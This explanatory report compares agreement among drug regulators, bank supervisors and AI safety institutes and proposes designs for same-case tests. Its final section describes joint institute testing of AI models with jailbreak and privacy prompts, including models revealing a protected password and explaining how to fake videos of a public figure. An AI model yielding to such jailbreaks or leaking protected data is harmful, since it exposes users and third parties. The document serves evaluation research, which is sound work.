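The four regulators' messages differed even on the 40 risks that all of them warned about. *Safety warnings on the same harmful effects of medicines*, by Perry, Bhasale and colleagues, found that at least one regulator mentioned deaths for 26 of these risks, but all four did so for only eight. In the summer of 2011, the American, British and Australian regulators cited the same two studies and confirmed a link between pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, and bladder cancer. Canada's regulator was still investigating and did not confirm the risk until April 2012. Australia's regulator noted that men were at higher risk, while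 Britain's urged care with elderly patients, according to Kemp‐Casey, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories*.

A simple count of warnings treats all of this as agreement and leaves out delays. Canada took almost a year longer than the United States and Australia to warn that statins, a group of cholesterol drugs, could raise the risk of diabetes, according to Medical Xpress' *Are Canadians kept in the dark about new risks of medicines?* (2019).

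### Approvals of new drugs

Regulators agree far more often about approvals. Kashoki and colleagues, officials at the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications for new drugs between 2014 and 2016. The agencies reached the same initial decision in 91% of cases, and agreement rose to 98% after companies resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination, according to Paquet.

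*EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA initially declined eight drugs that the EMA approved, and the EMA declined one that the FDA approved. The agencies' final decisions differed on two drugs, which only the EMA approved: the fertility treatment corifollitropin alfa and the muscular dystrophy treatment ataluren.

According to the EMA, its decisions differed from the FDA's most often because the agencies reached different conclusions about whether a drug worked. The second most common reason was that they had received different clinical data. Companies usually applied to the FDA first, so the EMA often saw additional trials or longer follow-up of the same patients.

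Differences in procedure also made the agencies look further apart than they were. When the FDA approved a drug at the second attempt, it had usually just received data that the EMA had seen during its first review, sometimes because the EMA had paused that review to ask for them. The two agencies had raised very similar scientific questions, but the FDA had turned the application down while the EMA kept it open.

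Some disagreements were about how to interpret the same evidence. The FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease because patients taking it in a trial had, on average, fewer hospital visits for painful crises than patients on a placebo. In 2019 the EMA's expert committee concluded that the main study had not shown this benefit. The agencies also differed over Leqembi, an Alzheimer's drug that received full US approval in 2023. The EMA committee recommended against it in July 2024 but reversed its position after the makers appealed, according to PharmaVoice.

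Regulators can also approve the same drug for different uses. Of the 134 new drugs that American, European and Swiss regulators all approved between 2007 and 2016, more than three quarters had different approved uses, according to RAPS's *FDA Approves Drugs Before EMA and Swissmedic, Comparison Finds*.

Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, counted 583 new drugs approved by the FDA and 424 by the EMA from 2013 to 2023. The FDA alone approved 185 drugs, and the EMA alone approved 42. These 227 drugs can't all be counted as disagreements, because a company may have applied to only one agency. The number approved only by the FDA rose from 4 in 2016 to 43 in 2023, the last year of the study, probably in part because the EMA had not had time to decide on the newest drugs.

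*FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 cancer treatments that the FDA approved on preliminary evidence between 2019 and 2023, before any other agency had approved them. By January 2025 the EMA had approved 28 of them, Australia 20 and Japan 15. The later agencies relied largely on the same kinds of trial and measures of benefit as the FDA. But the EMA often used more recent data or a broader group of patients. Japan analysed Japanese patients separately and used its standard approval route in 14 of its 15 cases.

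### Choosing which drugs deserve extra help

The FDA and the EMA each have a programme that gives promising drugs for serious unmet needs more advice and attention during development, and comparing their decisions on the same drugs comes close to a test of shared priorities. Hanaizi, Kweder and colleagues (2022), in *Considering Global Development?*, found 151 cases in which companies had applied to both programmes for the same drug and disease. Both agencies accepted 42 and rejected 51, so they agreed in 62% of cases. Random decisions at the same acceptance rates would have matched about half the time, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.25.

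Hanaizi and colleagues had access to both agencies' internal files and looked for the cause of each of the 58 disagreements:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agencies had received different data | 7 |
| The programmes had different rules | 13 |
| Patients in the two regions had different treatments available | 4 |
| The agencies interpreted the same data differently | 34 |

Most of the disagreements over rules arose because the EMA usually reserves its programme for drugs early in development. The 34 differences of interpretation are better evidence that the agencies judged differently, but Hanaizi and colleagues did not check whether each agency was consistent with itself, so two teams within the FDA might have disagreed just as often.

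Seven of the 34 cases concerned cancer drugs. In all seven, the FDA accepted the drug and the EMA refused it because they disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient. If inconsistent staff had caused these disagreements, the stricter agency should have varied from case to case. If each agency were equally likely to be stricter, the chance of the same one being stricter all seven times would be 1 in 64. The agencies therefore probably had different decision thresholds for early cancer data, although this evidence is indirect and seven cases are few.

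### Why agreement on approvals does not extend to warnings

Regulators agree less when they have more freedom over what to act on. *Mandatory requirements for pediatric drug development in the EU and the US* compares decisions about whether companies must study a new drug in children, and the table below also includes this comparison.

| Decision | Authorities | Cases | All agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
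| Approve a new drug (first decision) | US, EU | 107 | 91% |
| Require studies in children | US, EU | 131 | 83% |
| Give a drug extra help | US, EU | 151 | 62% |
| Publish a particular safety notice | France, Netherlands, Spain, UK | 95 | 21% |
| Warn about a particular risk | Australia, Canada, UK, US | 573 | 7% |

The last two figures are lower partly because four regulators had to agree instead of two. Pairs of the European regulators agreed on 33% to 73% of the safety notices, still well below the rate for approvals.

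When a company applies for approval, the regulator has to answer a specific question using the file the company supplies. A warning needs no application, so the regulator must first notice the risk, then decide that it deserves staff time, and then choose how to announce it. It can also do nothing and leave no record. An AI institute's choice of which risks to study is much more like a warning than an approval, so the 91% figure is a poor guide to how often institutes would choose the same risks.

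High agreement on approvals also results partly from high approval rates. Companies rarely pay for an application they expect to fail. If two agencies each approved 90% of applications at random, they would agree on 82% of them.

The warning studies have the opposite problem because they include only risks that at least one regulator warned about. If the four regulators had also considered 5,000 minor risks and all stayed silent, they would have agreed on 5,040 of 5,573 risks, or 90%, without changing any warnings. The 7% figure is more useful to a prospective partner, since joint work concerns risks that at least one side wants to act on. An analyst comparing AI institutes should still state which risks the count leaves out.

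The quality of the evidence also affects how much agencies agree. An application for approval normally contains completed trials, while a warning may rest on a few reports or an unfinished study. Hanaizi and colleagues were not surprised that experts disagreed about early data on promising drugs. Evidence about the most serious AI risks is usually early too, so institutes have more room to disagree than two agencies reading the same finished trial.

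### Whether regulators put the guidelines into practice

Regulators might act differently because some adopted the common guidelines without applying them. ICH has published surveys on this since 2019. In the first, every regulator that had implemented a guideline said it was applying that guideline in day-to-day practice, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Companies mostly agreed, but they disagreed with the regulators about some guidelines, including those on the formats for safety data and electronic applications.

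The next survey covered ten newer members and observers. *ICH survey shows strong level of guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2021) reports that most of the 55 guidelines were in use among them. By 2024 the survey had grown to 64 guidelines, according to Citeline's *ICH Guidelines*. All 19 invited authorities replied, as did 26 companies, or 70% of those invited. GMP Publishing's *ICH* reports that implementation was strong and that the companies' impressions generally matched the authorities' own accounts.

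The companies' answers make these results more credible than self-assessment alone. However, the surveys asked only whether each authority followed a guideline, and two authorities can follow the same guideline but interpret it differently. Industry respondents to another survey said that varying interpretations of ICH guidelines were holding back new technology, according to SmartBrief's *Industry, regulators rally against barriers to innovation*. This complaint is compatible with high rates of implementation, though companies may exaggerate the problem because they have an interest in lighter and more uniform regulation.

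The guidelines also leave some decisions open. The FDA official who criticised the warning study wrote that each regulator has its own criteria for issuing advisories. He added that regulators share safety information mainly to understand one another's reasons, not to reach the same outcome. Two regulators could therefore follow every ICH guideline and still warn about different risks.

### Adoption in name only

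Accounting researchers have found a way to test whether real change accompanied the adoption of a standard. Companies have considerable freedom in how they apply the International Financial Reporting Standards. In *Adopting a Label*, Daske, Hail and colleagues (2013) suspected that some companies were "label" adopters, which made few changes and adopted the standards "more in name", while others were "serious" adopters, which adopted them as part of a wider effort to be open with investors.

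Since both groups announced the same standards, the researchers looked for other changes around the time of the switch. They used three kinds of evidence:

- **Incentives to be open.** A company that grows, sells more abroad or gains more outside shareholders has more reason to inform investors.
- **Reporting behaviour.** The researchers compared accruals, which are income and costs recorded before or after the cash changes hands, with actual cash flows. Large accruals leave managers more room to shape reported profits.
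- **Outside scrutiny.** The researchers looked at how many financial analysts followed the company.

Companies whose incentives, behaviour or scrutiny had moved further towards openness counted as serious.

Daske and colleagues then looked at liquidity, meaning how easily investors can trade a company's shares, and the cost of capital, meaning the return investors demand for their money. Among companies that adopted the standards voluntarily, neither measure changed much on average. But they found that liquidity rose and the cost of capital fell around serious adoptions, while label adoptions brought no such benefit. The results were similar when governments made the standards compulsory.

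The study does not prove that the standards caused the benefits, even for serious adopters. Shares in a company that was attracting more analysts and foreign customers might have become easier to trade even under its old accounting rules. Daske and colleagues warned that the effects also reflect changes in companies' incentives and broader reporting strategies. The study also concerns companies, which profit from investors' trust, whereas a public body may gain little from applying a guideline thoroughly.

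The method would still work for AI institutes. NAAIMES's guide and the Network's consensus give members common advice on testing, and a partner could compare an institute's reports from before and after it endorsed that advice. Suppose ten institutes endorse the advice to give estimates of uncertainty. In five, the share of reports with such estimates rises from 20% to 80%, and in the other five it stays at 20%. The average rises to 50%, but no institute's share is close to that, so a prospective partner should look at the individual institute's reports.

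### When different decisions do not mean different priorities

Regulators that appear to judge the same product often have different evidence. According to RAPS, a study of 20 cell and gene therapy trials that companies had submitted to both the FDA and the EMA found that the agencies had the same clinical evidence for only four. High agreement can also be hard to interpret. The FDA reported that it and the EMA reached the same outcome for 95% of shared generic drug applications between 2017 and 2020, but it had not checked whether the data submitted to each agency were similar.

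Comparing only decisions based on the same evidence can leave very few cases. *New drug submissions in Canada* examined drugs that companies had withdrawn or that Health Canada had refused. Health Canada and the EMA had clearly considered the same information in only five cases, and the outcomes differed in two of them. In both, the company withdrew its Canadian application while Europe approved the drug. A withdrawal may reflect a regulator's doubts or a company's commercial plans, so these two cases do not establish that the regulators disagreed.

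Authorities also receive applications from different companies at different times. Lau and Seifert found that 59% of the companies holding FDA approvals were based in the United States, while 45% of those holding EMA approvals were based in the EU. In the cancer study by Kim and colleagues, companies typically applied to the EMA 27 days after applying to the FDA, and to the Australian regulator more than 600 days after. A regulator that decides two years later may know more about the drug, and its patients may have other treatments by then. AI institutes face the same problem when one receives a model before release and another gets it only after release.

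Authorities can also make similar decisions without reaching them independently. Pérez-Salazar, Yataco-Camarena and Rodríguez-Tanta (2026) found in *Characterization of the safety notes of pharmaceutical products* that the Peruvian and Chilean authorities based their safety notices mainly on FDA alerts. If both repeat the same American warning, their agreement shows that they trust the FDA and perhaps lack the staff to investigate for themselves. A small AI institute that adopts a larger partner's list of risks would produce the same kind of agreement.

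An analyst comparing AI institutes should therefore find the cause of each difference before counting it as a difference in priorities, as Hanaizi and colleagues did for the two medicines agencies. Even the 34 disagreements over the same data may reflect different thresholds for evidence, since two agencies can consider a disease equally urgent while one wants a larger trial. Regulators can remove differences in data by assessing one drug file jointly, but this will not show which drugs each would have assessed first.

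## Giving several authorities the same bank portfolio or drug application

When medicines regulators reach different decisions, they have often seen different data or decided at different times. A same-case test rules out both explanations by giving several bodies identical material in the same period. Each body judges the material separately, and an analyst compares the answers. Any differences must then come from the bodies' own methods, rules, decision thresholds or inconsistency.

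Suppose one institute rates the AI models it tested this year an average of 3 out of 5 for danger, and another rates the models it tested an average of 4. The second institute may be stricter, or it may have tested more dangerous models. If both had rated the same ten models from the same test results, differences between the models could not explain the gap.

Bank supervisors have used this design since 2012. The banks made most of the judgments with their own risk models, but supervisors approve those models and adjust the results. The tests therefore show how both banks and authorities can reach different answers under the same rules.

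### Risk-weighted assets

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. To calculate the risk-weighted assets, the bank multiplies each asset by a weight that rises with the asset's risk and adds up the results. Under the 1988 Basel accord, a company loan had a weight of 100%, a home loan 50% and a rich country's government bond 0%. A bank with £100 million of each had risk-weighted assets of £150 million, so it needed £12 million of capital to meet the 8% minimum.

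Once banks could estimate risk weights with their own models, two banks could give the same loan different weights. The bank with the lower weight would report a higher capital ratio without holding more capital. Investors who saw low risk-weighted assets could not tell whether a bank held safer assets or used a model that gave lower weights. According to a regulatory text on Better Regulation, investors lost confidence in ratios calculated under the earlier Basel standards.

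### One ranking, different levels

The Basel Committee published the results of three same-portfolio tests in 2013. One covered credit risk, the risk that borrowers will not repay. The Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) first uses supervisory data from more than 100 major banks to compare their actual assets. Most of the variation in risk-weighted assets came from broad differences in what the banks held. This variation was intended, because a bank that lends to risky companies should have higher risk-weighted assets than one that lends to safe ones. But differences in bank and supervisory practices also caused material variation.

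To isolate those practices, the Committee asked 32 major international banks to assess the same governments, banks and companies as borrowers. The banks ranked the borrowers in much the same order but gave different estimates of the chance that a borrower would default and of the share of the loan that would then be lost.

For some outlying banks, these differences could move a capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though most banks fell within a narrower range. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of capital and, by the typical bank's estimates, £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, which gives a ratio of 10%. For the same loans, the most cautious estimates would give risk-weighted assets of £125 billion and a ratio of 8%, while the most generous would give about £83 billion and a ratio of 12%.

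The banks disagreed least about companies and most about governments. The Basel Committee suggested that they disagreed partly because they had little data, since few of the borrowers in the test portfolios had ever defaulted. AI institutes have even less data on catastrophes than the banks had on defaults.

When two institutions rank risks similarly but estimate them at different levels, the difference matters to a prospective partner. Suppose one bank puts three borrowers' chances of default at 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%, and another puts them at 0.2%, 1% and 4%. Kendall's tau, which compares only the order, is 1. If both banks refuse to lend when the chance exceeds 1.5%, they will both refuse only the third borrower, but with a limit of 0.8% the second bank will also refuse the second borrower. Two institutes could likewise agree on which of several models is most dangerous but disagree on how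 many need new safeguards.

### Market-risk tests and the part supervisors played

The other two tests covered market risk, the risk of losses when prices move. In the first, 15 internationally active banks received 26 invented portfolios, most of them simple, of shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and credit products. Each bank calculated the portfolios' risk over 20 trading days. The main measure was value at risk, which for capital purposes is the loss that a bank expects a portfolio to exceed only 1% of the time.

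A bank then multiplies its model's result by at least three to get its capital requirement, and a supervisor can raise the multiplier. If two banks both calculate a value at risk of £10 million but their supervisors set multipliers of three and four, the requirements are £30 million and £40 million. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributed about a quarter of the total variation in one diversified portfolio to multipliers.

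Supervisors also contributed to the variation in other ways. Some, for example, did not let banks count the benefit of diversifying across types of risk. The Basel Committee noted that supervisors typically do not disclose such measures, particularly those for individual banks. An outsider comparing published figures could therefore have mistaken the effect of a supervisor's decision for the effect of a bank's model. Most of the remaining variation came from a few choices that banks made when they built their models.

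The second market-risk test, described in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), included more complex products. Seventeen banks in nine jurisdictions assessed up to 42 portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirements was between 24% and 30% of the mean. If the mean was £100 million, a bank one standard deviation above it would have needed up to £130 million for the portfolio, and a bank one standard deviation below it as little as £70 million.

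Banks disagreed more about the risk of some individual positions than about the risk of large mixed portfolios, because quirks in how they modelled each position mattered less when there were many. They still disagreed about how much mixing positions reduced risk. For the largest portfolio, the reduction ranged from 60% to 87% across their value-at-risk models. If the separate risks had added up to £100 million, one bank would have reported £40 million and another £13 million.

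An overall verdict on a model may hide disagreements between institutes in the same way. Two institutes could both call a model "moderately dangerous" when one is worried about its knowledge of biology and the other about its hacking skills. Institutes should therefore judge each hazard separately.

### Finding out why the answers differed

The Committee collected explanations for the differences between results, as well as the results themselves. The banks in the second market-risk test filled in questionnaires about their methods, and an international team of supervisors visited six of them to ask more detailed questions. The visits also helped the team find errors in the data.

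The Committee also tested suspected causes of the variation directly. It used data from the banks to recalculate each bank's value at risk with the same length of data period, method of scaling the results and way of picking out the worst 1%. This reduced the variation by about a third. The rest came from the profits and losses that the banks calculated for the invented portfolios.

The level of certainty required by the incremental risk charge, which measures losses from defaults and downgrades among traded debts, was probably not a significant cause of the variation. The charge is based on a loss so large that a bank should exceed it only 0.1% of the time, and estimates of such rare losses might be expected to vary widely. But when the Committee asked banks to repeat the calculation for their largest diversified portfolio at the 1% level used for value at risk, the results were not materially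 different.

The second test repeated some portfolios from the first. The spread in value at risk was generally similar, although it rose for shares and commodities, possibly because those markets had become more volatile. The spread in the incremental risk charge fell. Banks had had more time to converge on common methods, but the fall may also partly reflect a change in which models were tested, because some banks in the first test had used models that no regulator had approved.

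Supervisors caused a smaller share of the disagreement in the 2013 test than in the 2012 test because they applied a narrower range of multipliers. The earlier estimate of a quarter comes from one portfolio in one year, so it does not establish the share that authorities usually cause.

The Committee did not try to decide which models were correct or how much variation was acceptable. It thought some variety was desirable, since banks that all modelled risk the same way could make the financial system less stable. Similarly, AI institutes that always agreed could all miss the same danger. A same-case test measures agreement, and only later events or a separate check on accuracy can show who was right.

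### Annual tests in Europe

The EU's European Banking Authority runs a similar market-risk test every year. Its *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks in 13 jurisdictions, including every EU banking group that uses its own market-risk models. The banks assessed 105 financial instruments, separately and in combination.

The EBA measures disagreement with the interquartile dispersion:

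dispersion = (Q3 − Q1) / (Q3 + Q1),

where a quarter of the banks report less than Q1 and a quarter report more than Q3. This measure ignores the most extreme answers. It can also be turned into a ratio, since Q3/Q1 = (1 + dispersion)/(1 − dispersion). The table applies this to the average dispersion of three measures in 2025. Stressed value at risk is value at risk calculated as if a past crisis were happening again.

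| Measure | Average dispersion | Q3 as a multiple of Q1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 14% | 1.3 |
| Stressed value at risk | 27% | 1.7 |
| Incremental risk charge | 43% | 2.5 |

Average dispersion in value at risk fell from 27% in 2021 to 14% in 2025. This overstates the improvement, because dispersion was unusually high in 2021 and had been 18% in 2020. Dispersion in stressed value at risk rose from 21% to 27% in the latest year. Banks may choose different crisis periods for this measure, and the EBA found that those using 2008–2009 tended to agree more closely. Dispersion in the incremental risk charge has stayed between 42% and 49% since 2020, so repeating a test does not by itself make the results converge.

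In 2025 the supervisors' multipliers made little difference to the dispersion in capital requirements. The EBA estimated the dispersion at about 21%, and at 19% when it applied a multiplier of three to every bank.

The most useful result for anyone designing a test is that much of the banks' disagreement over the value of currency instruments in 2024 came from interpreting the instructions differently. Before calculating risk, the banks report what each instrument is worth. Average dispersion in their valuations of currency instruments fell from 19% in 2024 to 3% in 2025, mainly because the EBA had clarified how to record contracts to exchange currencies at a later date.

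The EBA gives national supervisors a list of banks with outlying results, and the supervisors ask the banks about them. In 2025 banks and supervisors satisfactorily explained all but a small number of the differences. An outlying answer is therefore a reason to ask questions, and some outliers turn out to be simple mistakes.

### What the Basel Committee changed

In October 2013 the Basel Committee proposed to give banks fewer choices in measuring market risk. It wanted to replace value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, and to fix several settings that banks had chosen themselves. It also proposed to simplify the model for defaults and to stop banks from using their own models for one especially complex class of investments. Before settling the rules, it tested them on hypothetical portfolios and published the results in *Analysis of the trading book hypothetical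 portfolio exercise* (2014).

The Committee followed with a wider package in December 2017, citing a "worrying degree of variability" in banks' risk weights at the peak of the financial crisis. The best-known part is the output floor. Once fully phased in, it prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give £100 billion and a bank's models give £60 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion.

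A floor can make results match even when the underlying judgements differ. A second bank whose models gave £70 billion for the same assets would also have to use £72.5 billion, which would hide the difference between the two banks' estimates. If the floor itself depends on models, it may not narrow the results at all. In the second market-risk test, the measure behind one such floor varied more between banks than any other measure for the same portfolios.

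The Basel Committee intended the final reforms to take effect from January 2023, with some parts phased in over five years. It reported that by the end of September 2025, the output floor and the new credit-risk rules were in effect in about 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions, but the market-risk rules in only about 40%. Risk.net's *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reported that about a third had fully implemented every revised standard. In March 2026 the Committee's oversight body said that about 75% of members had implemented the standards or would do so shortly (Basel Committee, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026).

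The United States is among the jurisdictions still writing their rules. Its agencies withdrew a 2023 proposal and issued new proposals in March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the new text set no deadline. According to Investment Executive, Canada has indefinitely paused its planned increases in the output floor because it was unclear when other countries would finish their reforms, and has promised banks at least two years' notice before resuming them.

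The Committee reviews members' national rules separately, but it will not test the consistency of risk-weighted assets again until members have fully implemented the reforms. No worldwide same-portfolio test has therefore shown yet whether the reforms worked. The improvement in Europe doesn't show this either, because it concerns value at risk, the measure that the market-risk reforms replace. More than twelve years after the first results, some of the authorities that ordered the tests have still not acted on them.

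### A parallel review of drug applications

In the banking tests, companies assessed invented cases. The EMA and the FDA came closer to what two AI institutes might do by reviewing the same real drug application at the same time. Their pilot began in April 2011 and was due to last three years, but the agencies extended it to March 2016.

The pilot covered "quality by design", an approach to manufacturing drugs. A company using it studies how ingredients and settings, such as temperature and mixing time, affect the finished medicine, and designs the process accordingly. It can then propose a "design space", a range of settings within which it has shown that quality remains acceptable. Once a regulator approves this range, the company can change settings within it without seeking approval again. Both agencies already followed the same ICH guidelines, but these were fairly new and left room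 for interpretation.

Companies volunteered for the pilot and sent the relevant parts of an application to both agencies. Reviewers at both agencies assessed those parts, discussed their views during the reviews, and coordinated their questions to the company. Japan's regulator took part as an observer.

The agencies published joint answers in 2013, after the first parallel assessment, and reported that they agreed on many points. Both wanted applicants to describe the product's intended quality and list the properties critical to that quality. Both also objected when companies sorted manufacturing settings into critical, "key" and non-critical, because the guidelines had no "key" category and companies could use it to play down important settings.

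Some differences remained because the two regions had different laws or established practices. European regulators expect an application to include evidence that the manufacturing process works reliably at full scale, or at least a plan for showing this. The FDA checks much of this when it inspects the factory. The agencies could settle differences of interpretation by discussion and publish a common answer. But neither could waive its own region's requirements, so companies still had to satisfy both.

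The pilot is good evidence that two authorities can reconcile many technical views when they work on the same file, but poor evidence of how far apart they were at the start, because reviewers who talk during an assessment may change their minds before anyone records the original disagreement. The companies also volunteered, so they were probably more confident in their applications than most. The reviews concerned manufacturing, where there is less to dispute than in weighing a drug's benefits against its harms.

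### How to design a same-case test

Institutes that want to measure how much they differ should each submit a written judgement before they discuss the case. An institute that sees a larger or more experienced partner's answer first may defer to it, which would make the two seem to agree more than they do. They can then discuss the case, as the medicines agencies did, and judge it again. Comparing the two rounds shows how much of the initial difference discussion can resolve.

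Each institute's written judgement should include the steps that led to it, because a yes or no alone doesn't show why two institutes disagree. Suppose two institutes read the same report on a model's hacking skills. Institute A expects the model to cause 30 additional serious attacks a year and calls for new safeguards, but Institute B doesn't call for any. If B expects only five attacks, the two disagree about the facts and could look for better evidence. If B also expects 30 but would call for safeguards only above 50, they have different decision thresholds.

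Each institute should also judge some cases twice, because inconsistent judgements can look like a difference in standards. Suppose institutes A and B judge 40 cases and disagree on 12 (30%). Several weeks later, the organisers mix the same cases with new ones, change their order and send them out again. A reverses four of its 40 original judgements (10%) and B reverses six (15%). Subtracting the larger reversal rate from the 30% disagreement, as in the calculation of the excess gap between surveys, leaves 15 percentage points that inconsistency does not explain.

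The Basel Committee's repeated portfolios did not test consistency. A bank's model normally gives the same answer to the same inputs, and both the market data and some of the models had changed by the second test. Human reviewers' consistency needs to be checked directly, which Hanaizi and colleagues did not do in their comparison of the FDA and the EMA.

The choice of cases can produce almost any level of agreement. Suppose institute A calls for safeguards when a model completes at least 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and institute B when it completes at least 50%. If the organisers choose models that scored 5%, 10%, 85% and 90%, the institutes will agree on all four. If they choose models that scored 35%, 40% and 45%, the institutes will disagree on all three. If they choose nine models that scored 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, the institutes will disagree on the two that scored 30% and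 40%.

The score at which each institute's answer changes is therefore more informative than the percentage of agreement. The evenly spaced cases show that A's threshold is above 20% and no higher than 30%, and B's is above 40% and no higher than 50%. The organisers can add cases within those ranges to locate the thresholds more precisely. Clear cases are still useful, because an institute that sees no problem with a score of 90% has probably misunderstood the question.

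Before the real test, organisers should try out the instructions on a few cases and clarify any wording that participants interpret differently. The EBA's experience with currency contracts suggests that this can remove much of the disagreement.

### Judging a case and choosing one

A same-case test shows how authorities judge a given case but not which cases they would have chosen to examine, so it measures decision thresholds better than priorities. Two institutes could give identical ratings to ten reports on biological weapons even though one spends most of its budget on the subject and the other would never have studied it unless asked.

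In the Basel credit study, the common list of borrowers removed, by design, most of the variation in banks' risk-weighted assets, which came from what they had chosen to hold. The remaining variation showed how banks assessed a loan, but not whether they would have made it. The EBA has a related difficulty because its test portfolios resemble the business of large trading banks but are less relevant to smaller ones. Partly for that reason, it has included simpler instruments since 2019.

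Invented cases also carry fewer consequences. An institute that calls an imaginary model unacceptable does not have to face the developer's lawyers or explain a delayed release to its minister. Its threshold for calling a real model unacceptable may be higher, by an amount that may differ between countries. The Basel Committee stressed that its hypothetical portfolios showed potential rather than actual variation between banks.

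A modified test can measure priorities more directly by making the institutes choose which cases to study. The organisers could send each institute the same 20 short case summaries and ask it to pick five for full study. Two institutes picking at random would share 1.25 cases on average, and four or more only about once in 200 attempts. An overlap of four would therefore be good evidence that they select cases in similar ways.

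The institutes would still be choosing from someone else's list. If the organisers left out fraud, an institute that cared most about fraud could not say so. The organisers could instead ask each institute to supply ten of the 20 cases without seeing the other's. The cases each institute chose would be evidence of its priorities, even before anyone judged them.

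## Joint tests of AI models by the institutes

Since 2024 the institutes have tested AI models together several times, often putting the same questions to the same models. Of everything they have published, these exercises come closest to a same-case test. They also provide evidence about the institutes themselves, because the participants had to choose which risks to test and people in different countries sometimes graded similar behaviour differently.

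### The first joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot exercise in November 2024 on Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts. These subjects were largely unrelated to the dangers on the institutes' lists. The main lesson was about testing methods. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of a later test, says earlier tests showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

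Around the same time, the British and American institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Both rounds of testing covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Within each subject the two institutes mostly ran different tests, so the results do not show whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from the same evidence.

### Ten languages and a new label

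The second exercise, in February 2025, had a cybersecurity strand and a larger multilingual one. Every member except the United States took part in the multilingual strand (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The participants tested two open-weight models (models that anyone can download), Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

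The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules, and 148 concerned privacy. Violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property had 100 each. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations, although they translated only part of the set into some languages.

Singapore ran the models in all ten languages and sent the answers to the other institutes with grading instructions. Human graders decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning relevant and unlikely to enable harm. An AI model, called the judge model, graded the same answers. The human graders accepted an average of 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's.

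During grading, the institutes added a "not applicable" label because some answers were neither acceptable nor unacceptable. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological father, one model produced a jumble about an American village, a film star and the actress Reese Witherspoon. The answer revealed nothing private, but only because the model had not understood the question, so it showed neither a safeguard nor a danger.

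The new "not applicable" label gave graders another way to differ. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the third exercise, some graders forced unclear cases into pass or fail, while others more readily chose "not applicable". This affects the published gap between human graders and judge models, because the gap excludes answers that humans marked "not applicable". Suppose a grader and a judge model disagree on 40 of 156 tasks, and 20 of those 40 are unclear. If the grader gives every task a pass or fail, the gap is 40/156, or 26%. If the grader marks the 20 unclear tasks "not applicable", the gap is 20/136, or 15%, even though the grader judges every other task the same way.

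### Disagreements between graders

An English answer and its counterpart in another language could receive different grades because the answers differed or because the graders judged them differently. Vij and colleagues attributed more than 80% of these mismatches to real differences between the answers. Singapore's institute graded the English answers and other institutes graded most of the rest, so the remaining mismatches, fewer than 20%, come closest to a published measure of disagreement between institutes.

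Some of these disagreements were about how much help is too much. One prompt asked how a rogue agent in a "digital war" had learned to disable copyright enforcement. The English and French answers were similar, but only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. In another case, a model accidentally repeated a password it was supposed to protect. The grader of the Mandarin answers, who worked for Australia, counted this as a successful attack, but the English grader did not.

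Korea reported 127 cases in which a jailbreak prompt succeeded in only one language because the answers differed. In another 19, the difference came from the grading, and all 19 counted as successful in Korean but not in English. If Korea compared all 251 prompts for both models, graders disagreed on 19 of 502 pairs, or about 4%.

The Korean and English graders may have interpreted the questions differently, since random errors would probably have gone in both directions. Korea's team attributed the disagreements to human error and rigid readings of the success conditions. One dispute was over whether "4ever" counted as the same phrase as "F0r3v3r". Such disagreements are weak evidence of how seriously each institute takes jailbreaks.

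Graders also interpreted the common instructions differently. In one Cantonese test, a model gave a warning and then explained how to make fake videos of a public figure for false news. Canada's grader marked this answer acceptable, believing that the instructions allowed it but doubting that they were right to. Yet Vij and colleagues give a similar answer as an example of an unacceptable one. In that case, a model warned a user about the legal issues and then explained how to run a DNA test on another person's hair. The Canadian grade therefore reflects the instructions more than Canada's tolerance for fake videos.

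Differences in law can also lead institutes to grade the same answer differently. Canada's team pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* came out of copyright there in 2016, 50 years after his death, which made a prompt about copying it without permission harmless. British copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death, so the same request would still raise a legal problem in Britain, and the two institutes could disagree even if each graded the answer correctly under its own country's law.

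These results don't establish that reviewers at different institutes disagree more than reviewers at the same institute. Korea used four reviewers, who sometimes disagreed significantly with one another and changed their minds on a second reading. Vij and colleagues give no rate for these disagreements, so an analyst cannot separate them from the differences between Korea and Singapore. Canada had only one grader for Farsi and one for Telugu, so an apparent difference between Canada and Singapore in those languages could be a difference between two people.

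Seeing verdicts from the same judge model probably also made the institutes' grades more alike. Japan's team noted that they could see the model's verdict while grading, and Korean reviewers sometimes reconsidered their own view after reading it. In the third exercise, the organisers kept the judge models' verdicts on a separate sheet.
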